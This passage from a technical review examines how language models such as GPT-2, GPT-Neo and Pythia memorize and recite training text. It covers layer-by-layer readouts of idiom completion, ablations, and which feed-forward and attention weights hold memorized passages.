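"To get there fast, you can take this" fails the first condition, since "route", "train" and "advice" all fit. "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because a model could predict "dogs" from "cats" without having seen the phrase. They argue that "crying over spilt" passes both. A model relying on general knowledge might continue with wine, water or juice, and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" is closely associated with milk by itself.

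They collected idioms from three published datasets and a language-teaching website, and split each one into a prompt and its last word. Three filters then removed 55.7% of the collection:

- Idioms of fewer than four words (48.5%), because a prompt like "break a" has many endings besides "leg".
- Idioms whose last word at least three of four small language models could predict from a fragment of the prompt (6.1%), such as "go back to the drawing board".
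- Idioms whose last word was too similar in meaning to a word in the prompt (1.6%), such as "boys will be boys".

This left 814 idioms with an average length of 4.7 words. An idiom counts as memorized by a model if the model's top prediction is the correct last word, or that word's first token if it has several. GPT-2 medium (345M) completed 364 idioms correctly and GPT-2 large (774M) completed 392. The two BERT models, which fill in a masked word at the end of the idiom, completed 230 (110M) and 305 (340M). One comparison group was the idioms that a model got wrong, and another was Wikipedia text of similar length.

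### Following one word through the layers

For each prompt, Haviv and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer readout, which they write as $p_i^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_i^\ell)$, where $E$ is the output matrix and $i$ is the position where the model makes its prediction. At each layer they recorded the probability and rank of the token that the model finally outputs. The rank is the number of tokens that score higher, so the top token has rank 0. When a model gets an idiom wrong, both values are for the wrong word it outputs.

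Suppose GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, completes "crying over spilt" correctly. The figures below are invented for illustration and chosen to fit the averages that Haviv and colleagues report.

| After layer | Rank of "milk" | Probability of "milk" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.65 |

At layer 20, "milk" is the most likely next token even though its probability is only 8%, because the other 92% is spread over about 50,000 tokens. If the model stopped there, greedy decoding would output "milk", but sampling would usually produce a different token.

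### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

In GPT-2 large, memorized endings rose in average rank until layer 20, while their probability stayed below 0.1. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion. The probability then rose steeply in a phase they call confidence boosting. The final probability of memorized endings was above 0.6 in all four models. For the other idioms and the Wikipedia text, it was about 0.2, and the two phases were weaker and often hard to tell apart.

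Layer 20 of 36 is 56% of the way through the network, but this is compatible with early retrieval because the model may have retrieved the information it needed well before the readout can show it.

The order of the phases is partly a matter of arithmetic. If $r$ tokens score higher than a given token, its probability can be at most $1/(r+1)$, so no token can exceed 50% before it ranks first. The softmax function also turns steady progress into a late jump. Let $s$ be a token's score minus the combined score of all the others (the logarithm of their summed exponentials). Its probability is then

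$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If $s$ rises by one unit per layer, from −10 to 2, the probability stays below 0.05 over the first seven layers and climbs to 0.88 over the last five. A prediction that ends at a probability of 0.2 has a final $s$ of about −1.4, so it stops before most of the steep rise. A network that worked at the same even pace on every prompt would therefore show two clear phases for confident predictions and less distinct ones for low-confidence predictions, even without a special process for recall.

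This matters because the groups differ in confidence as well as in memorization. A prompt with only one right answer tends to produce a confident prediction when the model has learned the answer. No group contains text that the model was not trained on but can predict just as confidently.

Haviv and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell memorized idioms from the rest, and its results suggest that final confidence accounts for much of the difference. In GPT-2 large, the classifier reached 83.3% accuracy using only the probability at the last layer and 84.0% using the probabilities at all layers. In the other three models, using all layers added between 3 and 7 percentage points. Ranks alone gave only 59.5% in GPT-2 large and 73.3% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Candidate promotion is therefore a weak marker of memorization for individual idioms, even though the difference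 is clear on average.

The averages also hide large differences between idioms. When Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, the probability of the correct word rose sharply from the middle layers in every cluster. Its rank varied much more between clusters. In the largest, which held 55% of the idioms, it was already fairly close to the top at the first layer, so the long climb in the average rank comes mainly from the remaining idioms.

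### Switching off feed-forward layers

To find out which layers the prediction needs, Haviv and colleagues turned to ablation in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

Here $m_j$ measures how strongly neuron $j$ responds to the current vector, and $v_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds, scaled by $m_j$. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such neurons. The researchers tested 100 memorized idioms, zeroing neurons in every run of one to three consecutive layers. In each layer of a run, they zeroed either the ten neurons with the largest contributions or all the others, then checked whether the predicted word changed.

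Zeroing all but the top ten neurons in the first layer changed the prediction for all 100 idioms. The effect dropped steeply over the first ten layers and more gently after that. In layers 2 to 4, it lowered the correct word's rank by about 60 places on average. From layer 11 on, the word usually stayed in first place, although zeroing three layers could still cut its probability by up to 33%. So the lower layers had more influence on which word ranked first, while the upper layers mostly affected its probability, which is consistent with the two phases.

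The first-layer result is not specific to recall. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers from GPT-2 models of 124M to 1.5B parameters and Pythia models of 410M to 6.9B, then tested them on a million tokens of random text from the Pile. Deleting the first layer left the models uncertain about nearly every next token. They describe this layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, so the later layers depend on it for any text. Deleting it would therefore impair a model's ability to complete idioms whether or not their last words are stored there.

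The rest of the pattern also appears with ordinary text, where models tolerate deletion of their middle layers well. The robustness of the upper layers may be partly specific to GPT-2, since swapping the last two layers left most of GPT-2's predictions intact but severely damaged Pythia's. Haviv and colleagues ablated the feed-forward layers only for memorized idioms, so their experiment can't separate damage to recall from damage to prediction in general.

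*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that in Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens was 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. The larger gap makes memorized text hard to disturb, and it would also hide damage to the upper layers.

A newer idiom experiment includes the missing control, though it tests meaning instead of completion. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations such as "old" or "sick" fit the figurative meaning, and "angry" or "mad" fit the literal one. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time, at the words of the idiom, with that layer's average output over all the idiom sentences.

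Replacing the outputs of layers 0 to 3 made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely. Replacing those of later layers had almost no effect. The control sentences used "die" or "kick the container" in place of the idiom. Damaging the feed-forward part of layer 0 hurt all the sentences, while the same damage to layer 1 hurt the idioms significantly more. The effect in the early layers also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 7B.

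Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found a similar depth in Gemma 2 2B with a different method. He compared the model's internal vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the one for "That was easy". By layer 4 their similarity was about 0.6, while altered versions such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. The attention heads connected the words of the idiom in layers 0 to 2, before the figurative meaning appeared.

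These results are better evidence for early access to stored phrases than the first-layer ablation in GPT-2, but both models were given the complete idiom and only had to interpret it. A model given "crying over spilt" has to produce "milk". It could recognize the phrase in its first few layers and need many more to turn this into a prediction. That would also fit the finding that GPT-2 large settles on the next word in its late layers.

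### Memorized facts

Haviv and colleagues repeated the readout with 17,855 factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", from a dataset that leaves out easily guessed answers. GPT-2 medium completed 786 correctly. They counted these as memorized and compared them with the other 17,069. The correct answers neared the top of the ranking around layer 16 of 24, and their probability then rose quickly. The incorrect answers showed no distinct phases.

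The average probability of the correct answers reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.21 over the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues suspected that, unlike the idioms, the statements had several acceptable continuations. When they checked 100 of the predictions by hand, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the top five tokens.

The drop could also come from a general process. Lad and colleagues found that the final layers of every model they examined contain many neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. On ordinary text, uncertainty about the next token rises again near the final layer in some Pythia models.

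Whatever the cause, the results for facts make high final confidence a less reliable sign of recall. The final probability for facts, 0.21, is about the same as for the idioms the models got wrong. The 0.62 was read from inside the network, and the model never outputs a token with that probability.

### How far to trust the lower layers

Candidate promotion happens largely in the lower layers, where the plain readout is weakest. These layers differ in format from the output matrix. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) also found that at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the readout systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's actual output does, and others less. The mismatch, averaged over text, is about 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068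 bits. In more than half of OPT 125M's layers, the readout often ranks the input token first instead of predicting the next token.

The plain readout works reasonably well on GPT-2, according to Belrose and colleagues, which makes Haviv and colleagues' main result more credible. It works badly on the GPT-Neo family, which includes the model that reproduces the D.C. Brief box. In an example with GPT-Neo 2.7B, the readout gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

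The tuned lens corrects for the difference in format and the bias with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts both so that each layer's readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. With this correction, predictions on ordinary text tend to approach the final output smoothly across layers. Some of the sharp transitions in plain readouts may therefore be artifacts of the readout method.

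Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it might use information that the model itself doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens and removed them from the model. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least partly on information that the model uses.

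The choice of readout matters most at the first layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that, with the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B. With the plain readout, most of the top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent. Frequent tokens still dominated with a lens trained to give "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, so the lens's training probably doesn't explain their dominance.

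This casts doubt on one detail of the idiom study. At the first layer, memorized endings had an average rank of about 6,000 in GPT-2 medium and 3,000 in GPT-2 large, roughly twice that of the comparison groups. Haviv and colleagues suggest that shallow patterns such as common word pairs raise the rank of ordinary predictions early, while an idiom requires the whole prompt. Their explanation is plausible, but the ranks come from the layer where the readout is least reliable. The starting difference also looks small on a logarithmic scale, and the groups differ more in the upper layers.

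### The same order in ordinary predictions

The two phases do not seem specific to memorized text. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages for text in general, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9B parameters. The first layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers gather information about the context, but the readout moves little toward the next token. From about the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the readout moves quickly toward the final output. In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

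Most of the movement toward a prediction thus happens in the second half of the network, whether or not the text is memorized. Lad and colleagues used the plain readout, which is weak in the lower layers and may make progress in the first half look slower than it is, but this would affect the results for idioms too.

Two steps also appear when models answer multiple-choice questions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* covers such questions in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The valid answers (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the later layers selected one of them.

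Activation patching supported this division without relying on the lens. The researchers took a vector from a run where the model labelled a review "positive" or "negative" and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when the swap was in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the swap was later, so by then the vector contained the set of possible answers. Candidate answers can therefore reach the top ranks before the model chooses among them, even without a memorized phrase.

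Later layers also change the ranking of the other tokens after the top token is fixed. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) tracked the readout of GPT-2 XL (1.5B) on 60,000 tokens of news text, leaving out tokens whose top prediction changed in the last 15% of the layers. For the remaining tokens, the model tended to settle its second-ranked prediction after the first, then the third, and so on.

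A copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights showed a weaker version of this order. An untrained network can't have memorized anything, so the architecture partly explains why a model settles on its top token early and then keeps processing. The experiment provides less evidence about confidence boosting, because it measured the order of tokens and not their probabilities.

### From idioms to whole passages

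An idiom is a short and unusual case of verbatim recall. Haviv and colleagues chose phrases whose last word is the same in any context, and such phrases probably occur in many different documents. In a memorized passage, the next word usually depends on the context. Almost any company's name would fit after "via email from", so the model has to identify the particular sign-up box. It then has to produce another 49 tokens, which may be settled at different depths.

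Results on ordinary text suggest that the depth would vary widely within a memorized passage. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports the average layer at which the final prediction first ranks top under the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, this was around layer 5 for words like "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The depth also depends on a token's position. In three-token answers to factual questions, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens also tended to need fewer layers than the first when the answer was wrong, so needing fewer layers doesn't indicate accurate recall. In the D.C. Brief box, "TIME" might need most of the network's layers, while the end of "You can unsubscribe at any time" might need few. An average over all 50 tokens would hide this difference.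 It would also include many tokens that don't require memory, since Huang and colleagues found that a control model could predict about a quarter of the tokens in their recalled passages.

Chen and colleagues applied the plain readout to actual passages in Pythia, OLMo, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder models of up to 32B parameters. They compared 32-token continuations that the models reproduced in full with continuations in which no token matched. In both groups, the probability rose gradually through the early layers and jumped in the later ones. They conclude that the late jump is mainly a general mechanism for producing output.

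Memorized tokens still had higher probabilities than the other tokens, often by more than 0.5 in the later layers. They also became highly predictable well before the final layer. The comparison group was the opposite extreme, so some of this gap probably reflects how predictable the text is. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the recalled information and later layers turn it into a prediction. The readouts fit this account but don't show what the early layers prepare.

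Attention patterns suggest that which layers matter most depends on how easily a passage can be guessed. Dentan and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to classify passages from the attention weights of Pythia models from 2.8B to 12B, then examined which weights the classifiers relied on. For extractable passages that a model could largely guess from the prompt, the lower layers mattered most. Gradients in GPT-Neo 125M also point to the lower layers. For the remaining extractable passages, which they call "recalled", the important patterns were attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

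This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which early layers retrieve the text and later layers only raise its probability. Haviv and colleagues had tried to filter out guessable idioms, so if Dentan and colleagues are right, Haviv and colleagues' examples should depend on the upper layers too. But the studies measured different things. The GPT-2 ablations removed feed-forward neurons but no attention heads, so they would not have revealed a contribution from attention in the upper layers. The classifiers found attention patterns associated with recall, but those patterns may not cause the output. A direct test would disable short-range attention in the upper layers while a model recites a passage, and do the same while it predicts unseen text with equal confidence.

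## Which weights hold a memorized passage?

A model's internal vectors exist only while it processes a prompt, so something in GPT-Neo 125M's weights must make "TIME" likely after the D.C. Brief prefix. To find the weights responsible for recall, researchers have measured how strongly the loss on a passage responds to each weight, changed or deleted small sets of weights, and frozen some weights during training. In models of up to a few billion parameters, the results mostly point to the lower layers, with the feed-forward layers as the main store. But the weights whose removal does the most damage are often attention weights, and in one 7B model, editing three late layers stops nearly all recitation. Recall may depend on these weights even if they store none of the text.

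### Gradients by layer

Stoehr and colleagues divided each of GPT-Neo 125M's 12 layers into 50 components: the key, query, value and output matrices of each of its 12 attention heads, and its two feed-forward matrices. They gave each component a gradient attribution score, the largest absolute gradient among its weights, and compared the scores for 50 memorized paragraphs with those for 50 paragraphs from the comparison group.

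As expected, the memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall. A larger share of their total gradient was in the lower layers, in both the attention and the feed-forward parts, while the gradients of the comparison paragraphs tended to be larger in the higher layers.

Memorized paragraphs may have smaller gradients overall than the comparison paragraphs, but a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers. This would explain two statements in the paper that seem to conflict. The text reports more gradient in the lower layers for memorized paragraphs, but a figure caption associates these paragraphs with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers". Both would be true if the text refers to distribution and the caption to size. As an invented example, suppose the comparison paragraphs have a total gradient of 100, with 40 in the lower half of the network, and the memorized paragraphs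 have a total of 30, with 18 in the lower half. The memorized paragraphs then have less gradient in the lower half (18 against 40), but it is a larger share of their total (60% against 40%). An appendix figure that sorts paragraphs into four groups by EM, from 0–10 up to 50, supports this reading. As EM rises, the gradients shrink overall and shift gradually towards the lower layers, with no jump at full memorization.

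The scoring favours large components, because the maximum over the 2.4 million weights in a feed-forward matrix will usually exceed the maximum over the 49,000 in one head's value matrix. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether attention or feed-forward layers matter more, though this bias doesn't affect comparisons of the same component across layers. It also makes it more notable that the value matrix of L1H2, the head that attends mainly to rare tokens, stood out most despite its small size.

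### Changing one weight in a thousand

To isolate what is specific to memorized text, Stoehr and colleagues adapted a method from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), a study of image classifiers. In those networks, switching off fewer than ten neurons changed the answer for more than 90% of the memorized training images, and the neurons were spread across several layers. A memorized paragraph is a harder case because the model has to produce 50 tokens instead of one label.

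The adapted method is a contrastive objective, a quantity that fine-tuning tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{CO} = -\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x^{NM};\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. Minimizing the first term raises the loss on a memorized paragraph $x^M$, which makes its continuation less likely. The second term, the KL divergence, penalizes changes from the original model's predictions on a batch of other paragraphs $x^{NM}$.

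The gradients of this objective gave a similar pattern to the plain gradients, and the value matrix of L1H2 again stood out. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two sets of gradients differ only in sign in the unmodified model, and the scores ignore signs. In that model, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. That leaves only the gradient of the memorized paragraph's loss, with its sign reversed. The divergence term has an effect only after the weights start to change.

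Stoehr and colleagues next fine-tuned the model with this objective for ten steps, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients. The goal was for EM on the memorized paragraphs to fall from 50 to 0 while the model's continuations of other paragraphs stayed the same for all 50 tokens. Fine-tuning only these weights lowered EM on memorized paragraphs more than fine-tuning every weight did, and it changed the continuations of other paragraphs less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% of the weights did not achieve the goal.

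They also tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with the one the model wrote when a token of the prefix was changed. Changing only the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as changing the full set. Overwriting was harder than unlearning, and in both experiments memorized paragraphs were difficult to remove without affecting other text.

The failure of the random weights is weak evidence about location. In its first steps Adam, the optimizer they used, moves each trainable weight by about the same small distance $\eta$, regardless of the size of its gradient. If $S$ is the set of trainable weights and $g_i$ the gradient of weight $i$, the loss on the memorized paragraph rises by roughly

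$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

For a given number of weights, this sum is largest for those with the largest gradients. The selected weights would therefore outperform random ones at first for almost any text and any behaviour, even one that involves the whole network.

By the same formula, full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, should raise the loss more than changing 0.1% of them, yet it removed less of the memorized text. Changing a small set of weights is therefore enough to stop the model from reciting. But the method selects weights regardless of layer, so its success doesn't show whether the lower layers are special. Fine-tuning the highest-gradient weights in layers 0 to 3 and, separately, the same number in layers 8 to 11 would test that. A model that has stopped reciting may also still hold the text. Huang and colleagues recovered many of the supposedly unlearned passages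 with slightly different prompts.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

An edit can succeed without changing the weights that stored the original information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for single facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate each fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, restored the original internal states at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into the feed-forward weights of one layer.

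Across 652 facts, the two results were almost unrelated, although they should agree if edits work best where facts are stored. At layer 6, where the edits achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8%. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location is necessary, or that another wouldn't work as well. They studied facts, but the same reasoning applies to passages.

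Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) proposed two benchmarks for localization methods in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* The first writes new information into a small, known set of weights and checks whether the methods can find it. The second deletes the neurons that a method selects and tests whether the model still produces a memorized sequence. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), the best methods learned which neurons to prune, and removing the neurons that one method selected, fewer than 0.5% of the total, reduced memorization accuracy by 60%. But *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that removing the selected neurons often damaged the recall of other sequences as well. Some of the neurons may therefore be needed to recall many memorized sequences.

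More recently, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited weights far from the lower layers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They had estimated the curvature of the loss along many directions, each a particular combination of changes to the weights. Where curvature is high, a small change in that direction makes predictions worse. Averaged over about 20 million tokens of training text, curvature is high for directions that many texts use and low for directions that matter for only a few passages.

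Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of these layers. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorized training passages, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of memorized historical quotations. The procedure doesn't require a list of passages to remove, although the researchers used memorized examples to choose the layers.

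The edit also damaged other abilities. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on questions that require remembered facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The model therefore used the removed directions for more than reciting memorized passages.

This result need not conflict with the gradients in GPT-Neo 125M. A 7B model may spread passages over more layers, or its late feed-forward layers may turn information retrieved in earlier layers into a prediction. In either case, stopping recall in a layer does not prove that the passage is stored there.

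### What one more copy does to the weights

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues examined how training writes passages into the weights of Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B. They extended a method called *ExPLAIND* (2025), which splits the change in a model's output into contributions from individual training examples and parameters. In the extended version, the change in a passage's loss at one training step is the sum of contributions from each sequence in the batch, from earlier gradients that the optimizer carries forward, and from weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

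$$I = -\,\|\Phi\| \cdot \|u\| \cdot \cos(\Phi, u)$$

The vector $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length is the passage's sensitivity, which is how strongly the loss responds when the weights move. The vector $u$ is one contributor's part of the update, and its length is the update size. The cosine of the angle between $\Phi$ and $u$ is their alignment. The optimizer subtracts $u$ from the weights, so a positive alignment lowers the passage's loss and a negative one raises it. At zero alignment, $u$ changes the weights without changing the loss.

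Self-alignment compares a passage's gradient with the update from that passage's own copy. It is below 1, even though both vectors come from the same passage, because the optimizer divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, which turns the update away from the original gradient.

Tracing every real copy through training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers took saved checkpoints, inserted each passage into a batch of text from the end of Pythia's training data, and calculated the update that batch would produce. Because the Pythia release lacks the optimizer's state, they had to leave out the gradients carried forward from earlier steps and estimate the rescaling. The results therefore describe what a copy would do at each stage of training, under an approximation of the real optimizer.

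They used 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences for each model, and two control groups of 32 sequences that the model could not recite, one with more than five copies in the training data and the other with five or fewer. In Pythia 1B, average self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. If the other two factors were equal, another copy of a recited passage would lower its own loss about twice as much as another copy of a control passage would.

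The other factors differed slightly, with recited sequences having the smallest updates and the highest sensitivity. The high sensitivity seems to conflict with the small gradients of memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M, but differences in method may explain this. Stoehr and colleagues computed the loss on the continuation alone, while Eichin and colleagues included the 32-token prefix, which the model may still predict badly. Eichin and colleagues also combined the gradients of all the weights instead of taking the largest one in each component.

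The two studies agree about the lower layers. In Pythia 1B, memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and their self-alignment was also highest there. Among component types, the feed-forward layers contributed the most to the self-alignment of both recited and recollected sequences, about twice as much as for controls. The attention layers' query, key and value weights also contributed much more for memorized sequences than for controls. For recollected sequences, the input embeddings contributed as much as the feed-forward layers.

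To check that these measures are related to memorization, Eichin and colleagues used them to predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would recite. At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B's training, a simple classifier was right for 75.0% of the sequences using only the new measures, 84.4% using only the loss, and 90.6% using both. Adding the new measures to the loss therefore gave eight more correct predictions. In Pythia 6.9B, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

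### Why frequent passages need their copies

Self-alignment does not explain why, if each copy of a recited passage has such a strong effect, the passage needs more copies than a recollected one.

Eichin and colleagues propose that other training text keeps overwriting recited passages. In Pythia 1B, updates from other text began to push against the recited sequences at about step 256, and their alignment with these sequences became steadily more negative until the end of training. The alignment stayed close to zero for recollected and control sequences. The opposition was strongest in layers 0 to 3, especially late in training, and weight decay also worked against recited sequences in those layers. Further copies would repair the damage. Recollected sequences seem to depend on combinations of weights that other text mostly doesn't disturb, so a few copies are enough.

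This explains how a rare passage could survive, but part of the contrast may come from how the sequences were chosen. The recollected group contains only rare passages that the finished model can still reproduce. If other text had overwritten a rare passage during training, no copies would have restored it, and it would not be in the group. Low opposition may therefore be typical of the few rare passages that survive, without explaining why the model learned them.

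Another possible explanation is near-copies, which Prashanth and colleagues suspected were behind many recollected passages. Training on near-copies could keep a seemingly rare passage memorized. The measured alignment can't rule this out, because a simulated batch of 1,024 sequences would seldom contain a near-copy of any particular passage.

The overwriting was weaker in larger models. In the largest ones, weight decay even slightly favoured the memorized text on average. This could partly explain why larger models memorize more of their training data.

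### Deleting a few thousand weights

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether recall depends on the weights their method identifies. They scored each weight by adding up its contributions to learning all 64 memorized sequences, then set the highest-scoring weights of the finished model to zero. At first, most of these weights were input embeddings. Zeroing them hurt the model's performance on the control text as well as the memorized text, so the researchers excluded embeddings from the main test.

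In Pythia 1B, zeroing 0.02% of the remaining parameters, about 160,000 weights, left almost none of the sequences extractable. The weights were ranked using only contributions from the first 2,000 training steps, less than 2% of the total. When the ranking also included contributions from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, about 16,000 weights, was enough. The smaller deletions raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1, which increases perplexity by up to about 10%, and only the largest deletions broke the model. In the other models tested, which had up to 2.8B parameters, zeroing some number of weights also ended recall with little effect on the control loss.

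The effect on recall may look larger than it is, because one wrong token makes the whole sequence count as a failure. If a damaged model still got each token right 90% of the time, with independent errors, only about 3% of sequences would pass ($0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$). A model could therefore lose nearly all its extractable sequences and still produce most of the memorized tokens. The researchers also used the same 64 sequences to choose which weights to delete and to test the effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether other memorized passages rely on those weights.

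### Learning with attention frozen

Surprisingly, most of the weights selected for deletion were in attention layers, even though self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers. This fits with the finding that removing a single attention head nearly ends recall in the smaller Pythia models.

The frozen-attention experiment by Huang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Pythia 160M still learned to recite frequent passages at about 80% of the normal length when only its feed-forward weights could change. The researchers also trained a version in which only the attention weights could change. Neither version memorized the less frequent passages. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for verbatim recall, while the model can mostly reuse attention patterns it learned from ordinary text.

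The claim that feed-forward layers are "strictly necessary" may be too strong. They contain 35% of Pythia 160M's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so the attention-only version had about half as many weights for storing the passages. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) shows that attention can store associations without any feed-forward layers, though these associations are simpler than long passages. The Pythia experiment is better evidence that new feed-forward weights are sufficient if the model already has trained attention heads and is trained on the passage often.

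Attention seems to add some memorization capacity of its own. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) compared ordinary transformers with versions whose query and key weights were frozen at their random starting values. The frozen versions memorized 2.25 bits per parameter, and the fully trained ones memorized 2.98. Random attention patterns were therefore enough for much of the memorization, but training them increased it by more than the larger number of trainable weights could explain.

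When Huang and colleagues swapped internal states between their control and treatment models, they also found signs of storage in both feed-forward and attention components. Most layers of the control model could do much of the computation needed to predict the next memorized token, even though that model had never seen the passage. The main exceptions were the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4, which probably hold some of the new information. All four are in the lower half of the 12-layer model.

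### A shared cue and separate stores

The deletion and freezing results are consistent with each other if attention supplies a cue that many passages share, while feed-forward weights store what is specific to each passage. A model could then learn a new passage by changing only its feed-forward layers, because the attention heads that gather the cue already exist. Damaging those heads would stop the model from reciting old and new passages alike.

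The most direct evidence for this division comes from much smaller networks. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Random bits have no grammar or topic, so a model can only predict them by memorizing them. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. By the end, the model had learned many of the new sequences and forgotten the old ones.

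They then put the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch back into the final model and kept its newer attention weights. Without further training, accuracy on the old sequences rose above chance. The old feed-forward weights must therefore have held information about the old sequences, in a form that the newer attention weights could still use.

The attention layer seemed to identify which sequence the model was reading. A simple classifier using that layer's output could tell 1,000 unfamiliar sequences apart with more than 80% accuracy from early in training, while accuracy stayed well below 50% when the classifier used the feed-forward output. The models also learned the second set of sequences faster than the first, which suggests they could reuse existing attention patterns. When attention was disabled throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences at all.

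These findings are somewhat tentative because recovery was above chance but not complete, and Nguyen and colleagues looked for the division of labour only in one-layer models. In language, a model also has many ways to predict the next token without memorizing it.

Eichin and colleagues found that some of what Pythia learns from different recited sequences overlaps. The gradient of one recited passage often aligned with the update from another, and until about step 20,000 most of this alignment came from attention in the lower layers. Their deletion method favours such shared weights because it adds up each weight's effect across all 64 sequences, so a weight that helps every sequence a little can rank above one that helps a single sequence a lot. Feed-forward weights that hold passage-specific information could therefore be important and still rank low.

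The selection might also simply reflect layer size. Feed-forward layers have about twice as many weights as attention layers, so each feed-forward weight may contribute less even if the layers contribute more in total. To distinguish these explanations, one could rank the weights for one passage at a time, delete the highest-ranked ones, and test the other memorized passages. If the model lost the ability to reproduce only that passage, the deleted weights probably stored its text. If it stopped reproducing many unrelated passages but still predicted ordinary text well, the weights were more likely part of a mechanism for recalling memorized text in general.

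## Is the trigger a stored string or an internal state?

Attention may gather a cue and feed-forward weights may supply the words that go with it, but it is unclear what the cue is. The model may have stored the prefix as a string of tokens and recite the continuation when that string reappears. Or the trigger may be an internal state that many different prompts can produce. In 2024, Huang and colleagues argued that it is an internal state, which they described as "distributed" and "abstract". Their experiments show fairly clearly that the trigger's own vectors do not supply the whole passage. The evidence that the trigger is abstract is weaker, and research from 2025 and 2026 on near-copies in training data offers another explanation for part of it.

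### What each hypothesis predicts

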